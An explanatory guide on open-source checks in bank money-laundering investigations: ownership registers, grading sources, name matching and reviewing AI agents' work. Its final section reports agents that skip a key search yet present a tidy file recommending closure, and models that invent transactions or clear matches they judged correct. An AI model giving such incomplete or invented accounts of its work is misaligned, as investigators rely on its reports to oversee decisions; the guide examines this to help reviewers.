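In the European Union, banks and the public have different rights to consult registers of beneficial owners. A 2015 directive made every member state set up a register and let banks consult it when they check customers. A 2018 directive opened the registers of company owners to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that public access because it let a potentially unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances. At least eight countries immediately closed their registers to the public, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Fourteen kept them formally open, but often charged fees, required identity checks or limited downloads to one record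 at a time.

The ruling left banks' own access in place but still affects what they can find. In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International, which campaigns for public registers, used Slovakia's register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. If journalists and campaigners can't make such searches, bank analysts will find fewer news reports about hidden owners.

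The EU has since replaced public access with access for people who can show a "legitimate interest". *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) explains that the law presumes such an interest for journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering, and for people who may do business with the company. That last group could include a bank outside the EU. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to adopt the detailed rules, and in September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 states that had not reported full adoption.

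By 25 November, Austria was the only one of the 18 that had put new rules into operation. It promises a decision within 12 working days, which could take up more than half of the 30 days a US bank has to file a report. Greece had passed a law but not started the access route, while Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament. France and Luxembourg both received a formal notice although they already run some form of access, so a notice doesn't mean that a register is closed.

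A few ownership registers are still open to everyone, but not for long. Bulgaria will end free access to its ownership data by 17 December 2027, as Соколова and Николов (2026) reported in *България затваря достъпа до действителните собственици на фирмите заради ЕС* ("Bulgaria is closing access to companies' real owners because of the EU"). In Estonia, anyone can still search by a person's name and find that two apparently unrelated companies have the same owner, according to Teige (2026) in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership*. An analyst would want to run this search on Tessaly and Dunmere.

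Shareholder lists may become harder to see as well. In September 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by 17 minority shareholders in Latvia, where the law put shareholders' names, identity numbers and contact details online for anyone to download in bulk. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all* (2026) states that EU law forbids publishing such data about all of a public company's shareholders without any condition on access. Some countries, however, are giving banks easier access to ownership data. KVK's *Access to UBO Register for vennootschappen easier* (2026) announced in October that the Dutch business register is doing so for recognised anti-money-laundering and sanctions institutions.

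The United States has almost stopped collecting company ownership information. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a non-public federal database of company owners for law enforcement. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already reported.

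Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. In October, 21 state attorneys general sued to stop the rule, which they say exempts 99.9% of businesses. FinCEN plans to finish deleting the data by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026).

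State registers don't fill the gap, because many list a company's officers or registered agent but not its owners. A US bank can ask its own customer who owns the business, but it has no such relationship with a company that only paid the customer, as Dunmere paid Tessaly.

### Grade the source and the information separately

The Admiralty system, named after the British naval staff who developed it, gives each item a letter for the source and a number for the information. NATO uses a version of it.

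| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

Dunmere's entry in the licence register would get A2. The state knows which licences it has revoked and has little reason to lie, but nothing else confirms the entry yet. A dated advertisement offering Dunmere's empty lot for rent in December 2025 might raise it to A1.

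Suppose a local newspaper had called Dunmere the busiest dealer in town in January 2026. An analyst would grade that claim B4. It gets a B because the newspaper usually checks its stories, and a 4 because the claim conflicts with the register and the reporter may have heard it from Dunmere's owner.

Suppose an anonymous forum post claims that a court found Dunmere's owner liable for fraud in 2021, and gives the case number. The analyst first grades the post F6. If the analyst then finds the judgment in the court's records, the grade becomes F1, because the records confirm the claim but the poster is still unknown. The case file should cite the judgment, not the post. An analyst who judged each item only by its source would have mistakenly believed the newspaper and ignored the forum post.

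One web page can need two grades. A company register may deserve an A for the date Dunmere filed a form, but the owner's name on that form comes from Dunmere itself, which might deserve a C or an F.

The system is less exact than its codes suggest. "Usually reliable" has no agreed percentage, so two careful analysts may give the same newspaper a B and a C. A grade with a short reason is more useful to a reviewer than a grade alone. Neither scale measures whether the information concerns the right person, so an A1 report about a different Dunmere does not help check the alert.

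### Five articles can be one source

An item gets a 1 only if the confirmation is independent, but repetition often looks like confirmation. For example, if five websites publish slightly edited versions of a company's press release about a new warehouse, the analyst has five articles but only one source, the company.

Suppose a customer has a 10% chance of being involved in a fraud, and a news report of the fraud is four times as likely to appear if the customer is involved as if not. One report raises the chance to about 31%. Five reports by journalists who investigated separately would raise it to about 99%. If four of the five copied the first, the chance is still about 31%, but an analyst who counts them as five independent reports will put it at 99%.

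Copied reports tend to have the same quotations and order of facts, and sometimes the same mistake. Searching for an unusual sentence in quotation marks often brings up the earliest version, and many articles credit a news agency at the top or bottom. The analyst then asks how the first publisher got the information. A second report adds evidence if its reporter attended the trial or interviewed a different witness.

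Sources of company data may agree only because they share an origin. A business directory, a commercial database and a map listing may all show the address that the company gave to the register. In that case, their agreement shows only that the address was copied correctly. A commercial database may also cite a news article that took its facts from an earlier version of the database, so each seems to support the other.

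### False pages and missing ones

A language model can write a company website, staff biographies and a year of local news in an afternoon, so fluent text is no longer a sign that a business is real. Some people plant such pages to support a cover story or push unfavourable articles down the search results. Others invent accusations against a rival or demand money to remove accusations. These pages can also mislead an AI agent that runs the search.

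The content of a suspicious site is the easiest part to fake, so the analyst should check things that its author would find harder to control. These may include the registration date of the web address and copies of the site in a public web archive. If a supplier claims to be ten years old but its site first appeared last month, the discrepancy needs an explanation, though honest firms change their web addresses too. An image search may find the managing director's photograph on a stock-picture site. For a news site, the analyst can look for a named publisher, reporters with work elsewhere, and coverage of events unrelated to the customer.

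A search for a person's name can miss real pages because people in the EU can ask search engines to remove certain results from searches for their name. An article removed from these results usually stays on the newspaper's website, so an analyst may still find it by searching the site's archive or using the company's name instead of the person's.

Analysts can also miss pages written in other languages. An English search for "beneficial owner Bulgaria" might miss the Bulgarian report on the closing register, because neither term appears in Latin letters in its headline. Machine translation helps once the analyst has the page, but finding it requires a search with the right words in the right alphabet. Machine translation can also blur legal terms, and turning "suspect" into "accused" changes what the analyst can fairly write.

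A search can also come up empty because pages have been removed or the analyst searched in the wrong language, so an empty result should not be treated as a clean record. Some databases also leave out whole groups of companies. A company formed in Ohio will have no entry in the federal ownership database, whoever owns it. Companies House plans to add notes to the public register for people who have missed the legal deadline for an identity check. Until it does, analysts can't infer anything about a director from the absence of a note.

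Some financial intelligence units in the Egmont Group survey described difficulties other than information overload, mainly in verifying whether a source and its information were reliable. They also lacked technology to process unstructured material such as web pages and combine it with financial data. Others mentioned subscription costs, websites blocked by governments, their own offices' internet restrictions, and the risk of revealing who was searching. Only 26% had a team dedicated to open sources, and 31% had an open-source database for their analysts.

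The group encourages the units to confirm their findings with domestic and foreign partners. A bank analyst has fewer such partners, so a claim is more likely to stay unconfirmed. The analyst should then record it as unverified.

### Limits on the search

Publicly available information about people is still personal data, and European law restricts what a bank may do with it. Criminal records have special protection. Article 10 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, *Processing of personal data relating to criminal convictions and offences*, allows firms to use such data only under official control or where a law with proper safeguards permits it. Only public authorities may control a comprehensive register of convictions, so a bank can't build its own.

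A new EU regulation gives banks that permission from 10 July 2027 if they meet the conditions in its *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024). The use must be strictly necessary to prevent money laundering or terrorist financing. The data must concern those crimes or the offences that produce the money, and must be accurate, up to date and from reliable sources. Banks must also have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions.

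The last condition affects how analysts write. "Customer is a fraudster" merges all four categories. "Prosecutors charged the customer with fraud in March 2024; no outcome found by 14 April 2026" lets the next reader see what is known and when to look again. An old conviction for drunk driving doesn't belong in the file because it has no connection with laundering.

An analyst who pastes a customer's name and account history into a free chatbot, or uploads a passport photograph to an image search, has given personal data to another company. A subscription provider may forbid a bank to copy full articles into a case file or pass them to an outside investigator, and many websites ban automated collection. The bank should settle these terms before analysts need the material, because a report with no saved evidence is hard to defend.

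The search must also avoid warning the customer, which lawyers call tipping off. In the UK, bank staff commit an offence if they reveal that they have filed a report and this is likely to harm an investigation. From July 2027, the European Union's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) will apply earlier in the process, forbidding staff to tell the customer or other outsiders that the bank is assessing, or has assessed, transactions for suspicion. An analyst can read the licence register without alerting anyone, but telephoning Dunmere's former landlord to ask whether the company was laundering money could break the EU rule, because the landlord is an outsider too.

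Some searches leave traces even when the analyst contacts no one. A professional networking site may show members who viewed their profile, and a company's website may record a visit from the bank's network. An analyst can avoid much of this by logging out of personal accounts, using a research connection that doesn't identify the bank, or reading an archived copy.

Even an official register may reveal a search to a company's owner. Estonia's planned rules could let company owners learn that a journalist had checked their records, although Teige reports that the journalist's name would stay confidential. Before using a register that requires an application, a bank should find out whether the register notifies owners.

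## Deciding whether the source is about the customer

The licence entry for Dunmere counted as evidence only because the address and the owner's name matched those on its company registration. Checking whether a source is about the right person or company in this way is called identity matching. Open-source checks often fail at this step because many sources give little more than a name.

### Why a name is not enough

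Many people share a name, and the same person can appear under different names. A reporter may write "Maria Lopez" about a customer whose passport says "María Fernanda López García". Hungarian and Chinese names put the family name first, and clerks sometimes reverse them. A customer who took a new surname on marrying may have a conviction under the old one. People on sanctions lists often have aliases. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions lists, classes some of these aliases as weak and accepts that a bank's software may not check for them.

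Names from other alphabets have no single English spelling. The Wolfsberg Group gives the example of Tchaikovsky, who may appear as Piotr Czajkowski, Pyotr Tchaikovsky or Piotr Chaykovskiy.

A birth date would settle many of these cases, but newspapers usually print only an age. Someone who was 46 on 10 March 2024 was born between 11 March 1977 and 10 March 1978, so an analyst who subtracts 46 from 2024 and looks for a birth year of 1978 will usually have the wrong year.

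Official lists also have gaps. The U.S. Treasury acknowledges in *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* that older entries sometimes lack details that are now routine, such as a date or place of birth. In July 2026 the department improved 22 entries, resolved 18 sets of duplicates and removed 84 people and organisations, including some that banks could not screen for effectively.

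Two companies' names can differ by only one letter or an ending such as "Ltd", and two American states can each register a different Dunmere Auto Sales. A registration number identifies a company more reliably than its name because the number normally stays the same when the name changes. But if the owners close a company and form another under the old name, the new one gets a new number, and an article about the first may be irrelevant to the second.

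### How fuzzy matching works

Screening software uses fuzzy matching to handle different spellings. It scores how similar two names are and issues an alert if the score reaches a threshold. One common measure, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other.

Suppose a sanctions list contains "Yuri Kolesnik", and a customer's passport has "Iurii Kolesnyk", another spelling of the same Ukrainian name. Turning the first spelling into the second takes three changes: Y becomes I, the first name gets an extra i at the end, and the i in the surname becomes y. The longer version has 14 characters, counting the space, so the similarity is 1 − 3/14, or about 79 out of 100.

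Another customer, Yuri Kolesnikov, has a different surname, but his name is only two insertions away from the one in the source. The longer name has 15 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/15, or about 87 out of 100. This is higher than the score for the customer the source is about. At a threshold of 75 the bank gets alerts on both customers, at 85 only on the wrong one, and at 90 on neither.

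Other measures fix some of these problems. Jaro-Winkler gives more weight to the start of a name, Soundex compares how names sound, and "token sort" puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them, so that "Kolesnik Yuri" matches "Yuri Kolesnik". OFAC's free search tool uses Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, and added a third algorithm in January 2021. OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) advises anyone who tested the old version to test again, because the same search may now give different results.

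A match score means little unless the analyst knows which tool produced it. LexisNexis' *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search* shows "Usama" bin Laden scoring 0.935 against "Osama" and sets the default threshold at 84%. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* gives 0.7 as the default for one of its models. It also describes an algorithm that can lower the name score when the birth date, country, gender or company number conflicts.

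In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve researchers Allen and Hatfield (2025) measured the effect of the threshold on 2,756 comparisons of organisation names and street addresses, including near-misses such as "Havin Bank Limited" and "Haven Banking Co." As they raised the threshold from 80 to 95, a larger share of the fuzzy matches were correct, but the software found far fewer of the true matches. Large language models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true ones, but they took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons that the fuzzy methods finished in seven milliseconds. The researchers left out people's names because so many on the US lists are transliterations.

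Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested people's names using 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers. With a threshold of 85, fuzzy matching found every listed person whose name was exact or had its words in a different order, but only 69% of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second method, which compares numerical representations of names, raised this to 74%, so the remaining 26% would never have reached an analyst.

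### Clearing a match by date or by name

A strict rule on birth dates can dismiss true matches. Huyut introduced a small error, such as a swapped day and month, into the birth dates of half of the listed people. A rule that escalated an alert only when the dates matched exactly then missed 49% of the listed people who had triggered one.

The Wolfsberg Group's guidance gives conflicting examples of how closely birth dates should match. One answer suggests tolerating a difference of a year either way, while the glossary describes software that discards an alert when the dates differ by a year or more. A bank that works out birth years from ages in newspapers should prefer the one-year tolerance.

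Language models handled names better than dates. Huyut's rule for dates did not distinguish a different surname from a different spelling, so it sent 298 innocent customers for further review, while the best of three models sent 7. But the models wrongly cleared 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people, whereas the rule cleared none after Huyut excluded 21 customers with faulty test data. One model often correctly judged that both the name and the date matched, then cleared the customer anyway.

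Another model treated small date errors as proof of a different person, which the written policy prohibited. Huyut notes that models made the same mistake in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a benchmark of records from 293 datasets, matched by human analysts. Huyut suggests using a rule to compare the dates and a model to compare only the names, but did not test that combination.

### From a shared name to a probability

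In this invented example, a bank is reviewing cash deposits by a customer called Peter Novak. The analyst finds an article from March 2024 reporting that prosecutors had charged a Peter Novak in the same city with smuggling cigarettes.

If 200 adults in the city share the name, and the article is equally likely to be about any of them, the chance that it concerns the customer is 1 in 200 based on the name alone. The article also gives the man's age, district and trade (boat repair), and all three fit the customer.

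Each matching detail multiplies the odds that the customer is the man in the source. The multiplier is how often the detail would match if they were the same man, divided by how often it would match if they were not. For age, that is 95% divided by 4%, or 23.75. The first figure is below 100% because reporters make mistakes and bank files go out of date.

| Detail that matches | If the same man | If another Peter Novak | Odds multiplied by | Probability so far |
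|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | – | – | – | 0.5% |
| Age | 95% | 4% | 23.75 | 11% |
| District | 90% | 5% | 18 | 68% |
| Trade | 80% | 2% | 40 | 99% |

Counting people gives the same answer. Of the 199 other Peter Novaks, about eight would be the right age, and on average 0.4 of those would also live in the right district. So a match on name, age and district, which many analysts would accept, leaves about a one in three chance that the article is about somebody else.

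The starting odds matter as much as the details. If only four adults in the city had the name, age alone would bring the probability to 89%. If 40 of the 200 Peter Novaks are customers of the same bank, one article can raise 40 alerts. At most one of them is right, and there is an 80% chance that all 40 are wrong.

Multiplying works only if the details are independent, meaning that among the other Peter Novaks, a match on one detail doesn't make a match on another more likely. District and trade may not be independent, because people who repair boats tend to live near the harbour. If 20% of the Peter Novaks in that district repair boats, instead of 2% across the city, a match on trade multiplies the odds by 4, not 40, and the final probability is about 90%. A father and son with the same name may also share a home and a trade, which leaves age as the only useful detail.

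The analyst must also count the details that don't fit. If the district and trade match but the age doesn't, the probability falls from 99% to about 16%. Some probability remains because the newspaper or the bank has the age wrong 5% of the time. A mismatch between two reliable documents is much stronger evidence that they describe different people. If a court file and a passport for the same person give different birth dates only once in a thousand cases, such a mismatch lowers the probability to about 0.4%, even if the district and trade match.

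A different trade is weaker evidence that the source is about someone else, since people change jobs. If the age and district matched, the probability that it was about the customer would still be about 30%. The Wolfsberg Group similarly treats birth date and gender as key identifiers, and profession and residence as weaker grounds for dismissing a match.

No analyst will know these percentages exactly, but the calculation still helps them decide what to look for next. At 68%, it is worth spending an hour to get a full birth date from the court file, whereas another article that repeats the man's age would add no new evidence.

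For sanctions matches, OFAC also advises firms to compare the full list entry with everything they know about the customer, and to ask for documents such as a birth certificate if they know too little. If the listed person is famous, published photographs may be enough to rule the customer out. OFAC previously told firms to phone a hotline when they found several similarities. Since 9 September 2026, its guidance has stated that it does not confirm matches, so firms have to decide for themselves and record how they decided.

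### What a confirmed match proves

Suppose the birth date in the court file exactly matches the customer's, and the man in the article is the customer. The analyst now knows that prosecutors charged him, but not whether he smuggled anything.

| What the source reports | What it establishes | What to look for next |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Someone accused the customer | Who made the accusation, and whether any authority acted on it |
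| Charge | Prosecutors chose to bring a case | The outcome |
| Conviction | A court found the customer guilty or accepted a guilty plea | The exact offence and any appeal |
| Acquittal | The prosecution did not prove its case | Whether other charges remain |
| Civil settlement | The two sides ended their dispute | Whether the customer admitted anything |

An acquittal doesn't prove that the customer did nothing wrong, because a conviction requires much stronger proof than a SAR. Facts that nobody disputed at the trial may still help to explain the account. But a file that mentions the charge without the acquittal misleads the next reader. Settlements are harder to interpret, because some defendants settle to avoid losing and others because a trial would cost more.

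The Wolfsberg Group describes an offence as passing from allegation to investigation, charge and conviction, and leaves each bank to choose the stage at which it wants an alert. A bank that chooses allegation will get more alerts, many of them of little value. Waiting for a conviction reduces the number, but a trial may end years after the money has gone. Because the group's sequence stops at conviction, banks and any software that scores adverse media need their own rules for acquittals and settlements.

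The analyst then judges relevance by the type of offence, its age and its link to the alert. Cigarette smuggling produces cash, so the article bears directly on Novak's cash deposits if they began in the months before the charge. A 2009 conviction for a bar fight would be irrelevant. A fraud conviction from the same year would be less relevant than the smuggling charge, but would matter more if the deposits resembled the old scheme. The Wolfsberg Group accepts different time limits for different offences. It also lets a bank set aside news in which the customer is not the subject, such as a report of a lawsuit the customer brought.

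The court file shows that prosecutors dropped the charge against Novak in January 2025. The analyst records the charge and its outcome together. The deposits still need an explanation, and the article is now little help in finding one.

### When an innocent customer pays for the mistake

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit in Dublin, California, and the dealer refused because Ramirez's name was on a "terrorist list". The credit bureau TransUnion had put the warning on his credit report. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, TransUnion's software compared only first and last names with the OFAC list. The couple put the car in his wife's name, as the Federalist Society recounts, and TransUnion eventually stopped including the alert in his reports.

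Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar warnings in their files. A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeal court cut to $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the evidence showed TransUnion had passed the warning to third parties for only 1,853 of the 8,185 people. The others had not suffered the concrete harm needed to claim damages.

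World-Check, a commercial risk database that many banks use, has lost or settled several disputes. Most of the documented ones were about what a profile alleged rather than about confusing people with the same name. The closest case to a wrong match involved Finsbury Park Mosque in London. The company that runs the mosque was formed in 2010, after the mosque was reorganised, but World-Check listed it under "Terrorism" based on press reports from long before then.

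The mosque's bank closed its account and several other banks turned it away, which the mosque attributed to its World-Check profile. It learned of the profile only in 2015, when the BBC told it. Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017) records that the publisher, Thomson Reuters, apologised, removed the allegations and paid damages and costs. Comparing the date of the reports with the date on the company register would have revealed the problem.

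The World-Check database correctly listed Mehmet Baltaci, a London businessman, as an honorary consul. In January 2020 it added another profile that linked him to terrorism as the "alleged associate" of two people on trial in Turkey. Banks in three countries then closed more than ten of his accounts. Refinitiv, the database's later owner, settled in April 2023, removing the profile and paying £10,000 in damages and about £180,000 in legal costs, according to The Telegraph's *Database giant used by banks wrongly flagged up businessman*. Refinitiv told the newspaper that it checks its data continuously and makes no financial decisions about anyone.

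Even when a match is correct, the listing itself can be open to challenge. Two children appeared on World-Check because their grandparents had held public office. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) reports that Refinitiv agreed to remove them in April 2026, on the first day of the trial. Because the case settled, the High Court lost what Comsure's *Refinitiv to delete politicians’ [PEP] grandchildren from its World-Check database* (2026) describes as its first chance to examine the UK's data protection rules on automated decisions.

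Ramirez learned of the warning from a car dealer, the mosque learned of its profile from the BBC, and both went to court. An analyst can often prevent this kind of harm in a few minutes by opening the article behind a database profile and comparing its dates and details with the customer's. When the evidence is mixed, as with a 68% match, the proportionate response is to check further, not to close the account.

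### When the bank dismisses a true match

In February 2023 Bank of Scotland opened an account for a person under UK sanctions, who had used a genuine UK passport. It processed 24 payments worth more than £77,000, and the UK's sanctions office later fined it £160,000, according to Duane Morris' *OFSI fines bank £160,000 for Russian sanctions breaches*. Comsure's *160k sanctions slip up* lists the differences between the passport and the sanctions list: one changed and one added letter in the first name, one changed letter in the surname, and a missing middle name. Yuri Kolesnik and Iurii Kolesnyk differ by the same three letter edits.

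The bank had another chance to catch the match on 7 February, when its separate screening for public office holders produced an alert on the customer, according to Comsure's *OFSI blog Bank of Scotland 160 000 sanctions breach penalty key points*. The account stayed open without restrictions until 24 February, and £75,000 of the money arrived in the last five days. Anyone who had used the 7 February alert to look up other spellings of the customer's name could have stopped nearly all of the money.

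Banks can also miss matches by relying on old decisions. Once an analyst has decided that a customer is only a namesake, many banks put the customer on a "false hit list", which saves a great deal of repeated work by stopping the software from raising the same alert again. But Mondaq's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence* describes an American institution that put a customer on such a list because a licence allowed the customer's transactions, not because the match was false. If such a licence ends, the software will not alert the bank. Each entry should therefore include the reason for the decision and the supporting details, and should lapse when the customer's record or the sanctions entry changes.

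## Reviewing an investigation that an AI agent has done

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search and database queries. Analysts who use a false hit list rely on a colleague's earlier decision, but those who use an agent may rely on a whole investigation they didn't do.

Suppose Tessaly's bank had given an agent the alert and the owner's reply and invoice on 17 April. A few minutes later, the investigator opens a finished file that cites twelve sources. According to the summary, Tessaly has started importing lighting and paid for part of it by selling showroom lights to Dunmere Auto Sales, an established car dealer. The agent found no adverse media and recommends closing the case.

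Much of this is true, but the agent never searched the state's register of car dealers. The file therefore omits Dunmere's surrendered licence, which was the main reason to doubt the owner's explanation.

### What changes for the analyst

Analysts who do their own searching know if a court website failed to load or if they gave up after the second page of results. An AI agent's finished file may contain only what the agent kept, so a careless search can produce the same neat paragraph as a thorough one.

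The investigator also asks whether the explanation on the screen is good enough, rather than what could explain the payments. People tend to defer to an automated answer once they have seen it. In the opinion piece *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, Karataev (2026) argues that success now depends less on getting information faster than on recognising when not to trust what a machine has produced.

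Vendors differ in how much work they give the agent. FIS, which supplies software to banks, is developing an agent with the AI company Anthropic. The agent assembles evidence from a bank's own systems and brings higher-risk cases to an investigator. BMO and Amalgamated Bank are among the first to work with it, according to A-Team Insight's *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI*. FIS presents it as a way to reduce evidence gathering, not as a replacement for investigators.

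Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic EDD Analyst* (2026) describes an agent that also recommends an outcome. The agent works on enhanced due diligence (EDD), the deeper review that banks give high-risk customers. Nasdaq Verafin also lets banks close some alerts automatically.

### From a name to a risk score

Knowing how an AI agent produces a file helps analysts review it. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes each step of a system that searches for adverse media. The three researchers built the system at the University of Luxembourg and released it as open-source software.

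1. **Search:** The system sends the person's name to Google, with a birth date or employer if the bank has one, and keeps the first ten results. It can skip social media and directory sites.
2. **Retrieval:** It downloads each page, removes menus and advertisements, and cuts the text into passages of several hundred words. For each question in the next step, it picks the passages that seem most relevant.
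3. **Three scored questions:** For each page, a language model gives a score from 0 to 1, with a written reason, for how confident it is that the page describes a person of this name, how negative the description is, and how risky the reported activity is.
4. **Final index:** The model reads all the scores and reasons, then gives a single score from 0 to 1 for the risk of doing business with the person, with a short summary.

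The system can miss evidence at every step. The relevant article may be the eleventh search result when the system opens only ten. If a page won't load, the system logs the failure and leaves the page out of the score. Because the model receives only selected passages, it may get the paragraph about a customer's arrest without the one about the acquittal.

The identity question is weaker than it looks because the model only has to judge whether the page describes a person *named* Peter Novak. An article about any of the 200 Peter Novaks in the city could therefore score 1. Extra details in the search can help find the right one, but the standard question doesn't require the model to compare the age, district or trade given in the article with the customer's.

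The system also averages each question's scores across all the pages. If nine pages about a customer's bakery score 0 for risk and one page reporting a fraud charge scores 0.9, the average is only 0.09. The model that sets the final index receives the individual scores, so it can still take the charge into account, but a reviewer who looks only at the averages would probably miss it.

Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their system depends on Google's ranking, can confuse people who share a name, reads only English, and gives an old article the same weight as a new one. They also warn that models can write plausible but false reasons for a score.

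The researchers tested three models on four groups of people: computer scientists who publish a great deal (the "clean" group), people who hold or have held public office, people on financial regulators' watchlists, and people under US sanctions. The table gives the average final index for each group.

| Group | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
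| Public office | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.063 |
| Watchlist | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| Sanctioned | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.730 |

All three models ranked the groups in the expected order. But a bank decides about one customer at a time, and a group average only sets limits on the error rate per person.

Suppose a bank used Grok 4.1 Fast and sent everyone who scored 0.5 or more to an analyst. With an average score of 0.863 for sanctioned people, the bank could miss none of them, if each scored 0.863, or 27% of them, if that share scored just under 0.5 and the rest scored 1. In the clean group, anywhere from zero to 3% of people could be flagged wrongly, which would be up to 3,000 people at a bank with 100,000 such customers.

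Chernakov and colleagues also plot how the scores are distributed. Clean names cluster near zero, while the scores of sanctioned people vary much more. But the researchers don't choose a cut-off and count the people on the wrong side of it, or give the number of people in each group.

The sanctioned people are also easy cases. A search for a well-known sanctioned name is likely to bring up the government's announcement or news reports, so the model only has to read the answer. A bank would normally catch these people anyway by comparing its customers with the sanctions list. The clean group is easy because a search for a prolific researcher mostly finds publications. An ordinary customer, by contrast, may have no web pages at all, or share a name with someone who does.

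The watchlist group is more like the customers a bank needs help with. It includes people whom regulators have fined, banned or warned investors about. Their average score is 0.179, so no more than 36% of them can have scored 0.5 or higher, and the bank in this example would pass over at least 64%. That may be right for some of them, because a regulator's warning can be minor or old, but the averages don't show which ones.

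### From an alert to a draft report

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a later stage, writing the narrative of a SAR. Before building it, the team gave raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases reasonably well, but in complex ones they invented contacts and transactions, even when told to add nothing. Correcting the drafts took all the time the models had saved. Newer models may invent less, but this problem led the team to divide the work among several agents.

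The system first turns the alert, payments and customer records into structured summaries, and hides personal details before sending anything to an outside model. Another component looks for warning signs and ranks the crimes that might fit them, such as a romance scam or the exploitation of an elderly customer. A planning agent uses this ranking to decide which specialist agents to start, and these examine things like the speed of payments, the countries involved, customers' messages and unusual locations. Another agent searches news, sanctions lists and regulators' notices. A writing agent then combines the results into a draft.

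An automated judge then checks the draft. It compares the draft's amounts, dates, countries and names with the original case data, and its description of the risks with what the specialist agents found. It also checks the draft against stored regulations and earlier reports that investigators approved. If it finds a discrepancy, it sends the draft for human review.

In Tessaly's case, this judge should detect the error if the writing agent changed $124,000 to $142,000. It would be much less likely to detect that a news article was about a different Dunmere. If the search agent had already attached that article to the case file, the draft would match the file and pass the judge's check for agreement. The judge also checks whether a draft contains the required references to negative news, but a reference about the wrong person could pass that check too.

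During development, Naik and colleagues used a different test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the system's drafts with reports that investigators had written about the same kinds of cases. Because the comparison uses human work, it can reveal an omission that the live judge would miss. But it rewards a draft for resembling the investigator's report, even if the investigator was wrong.

Six investigators from one financial technology company also rated the drafts from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues divided these scores by five and reported that the drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of investigators' time.

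Nobody timed the investigators. The time saving was calculated from their score of 3.06, which is almost exactly the middle of the scale. If all six had given the lowest possible mark, the same calculation would have produced a time saving of 20%. The team describes the system's score of 5 out of 5 for detecting unusual locations as perfect accuracy, but the score measures the investigators' satisfaction, not how many unusual locations the system missed.

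Naik and colleagues rejected what they call an "approve-and-go" approach and gave investigators a screen for editing drafts. The investigators' corrections feed into later drafts. Editing at least makes investigators read each sentence, but they can improve the wording of a paragraph about Dunmere without asking whether Dunmere still sells cars.

### How often models make the right decision

L1 AML Bench measures how often an agent correctly closes or escalates an alert, which neither of these papers did. Bretton AI, a company that sells compliance services to banks, tested 14 leading models on first-line investigations from a set of 79 cases. A model passed a case only if it decided correctly whether to escalate and wrote an accurate record that could justify the decision.

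*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, December 2026) reported that the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of 79 cases. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 37%, GPT-6 Astra 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33%. Each model is at most three percentage points ahead of the next, which is only two or three cases, so another set of alerts could easily change the order.

Across all 14 models, 65% of attempts reached the same decision as the human analysts, but only 28% of all attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. So more than half of the attempts that reached the expected decision fell short of that standard. A reviewer who checks only the recommendation would approve many of these files, and the bank would be unable to justify those decisions even though they were correct.

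The average pass rate fell to 13% in complex cases, where the customer had dealt with ten or more other parties. Every model failed 24 of the 79 cases.

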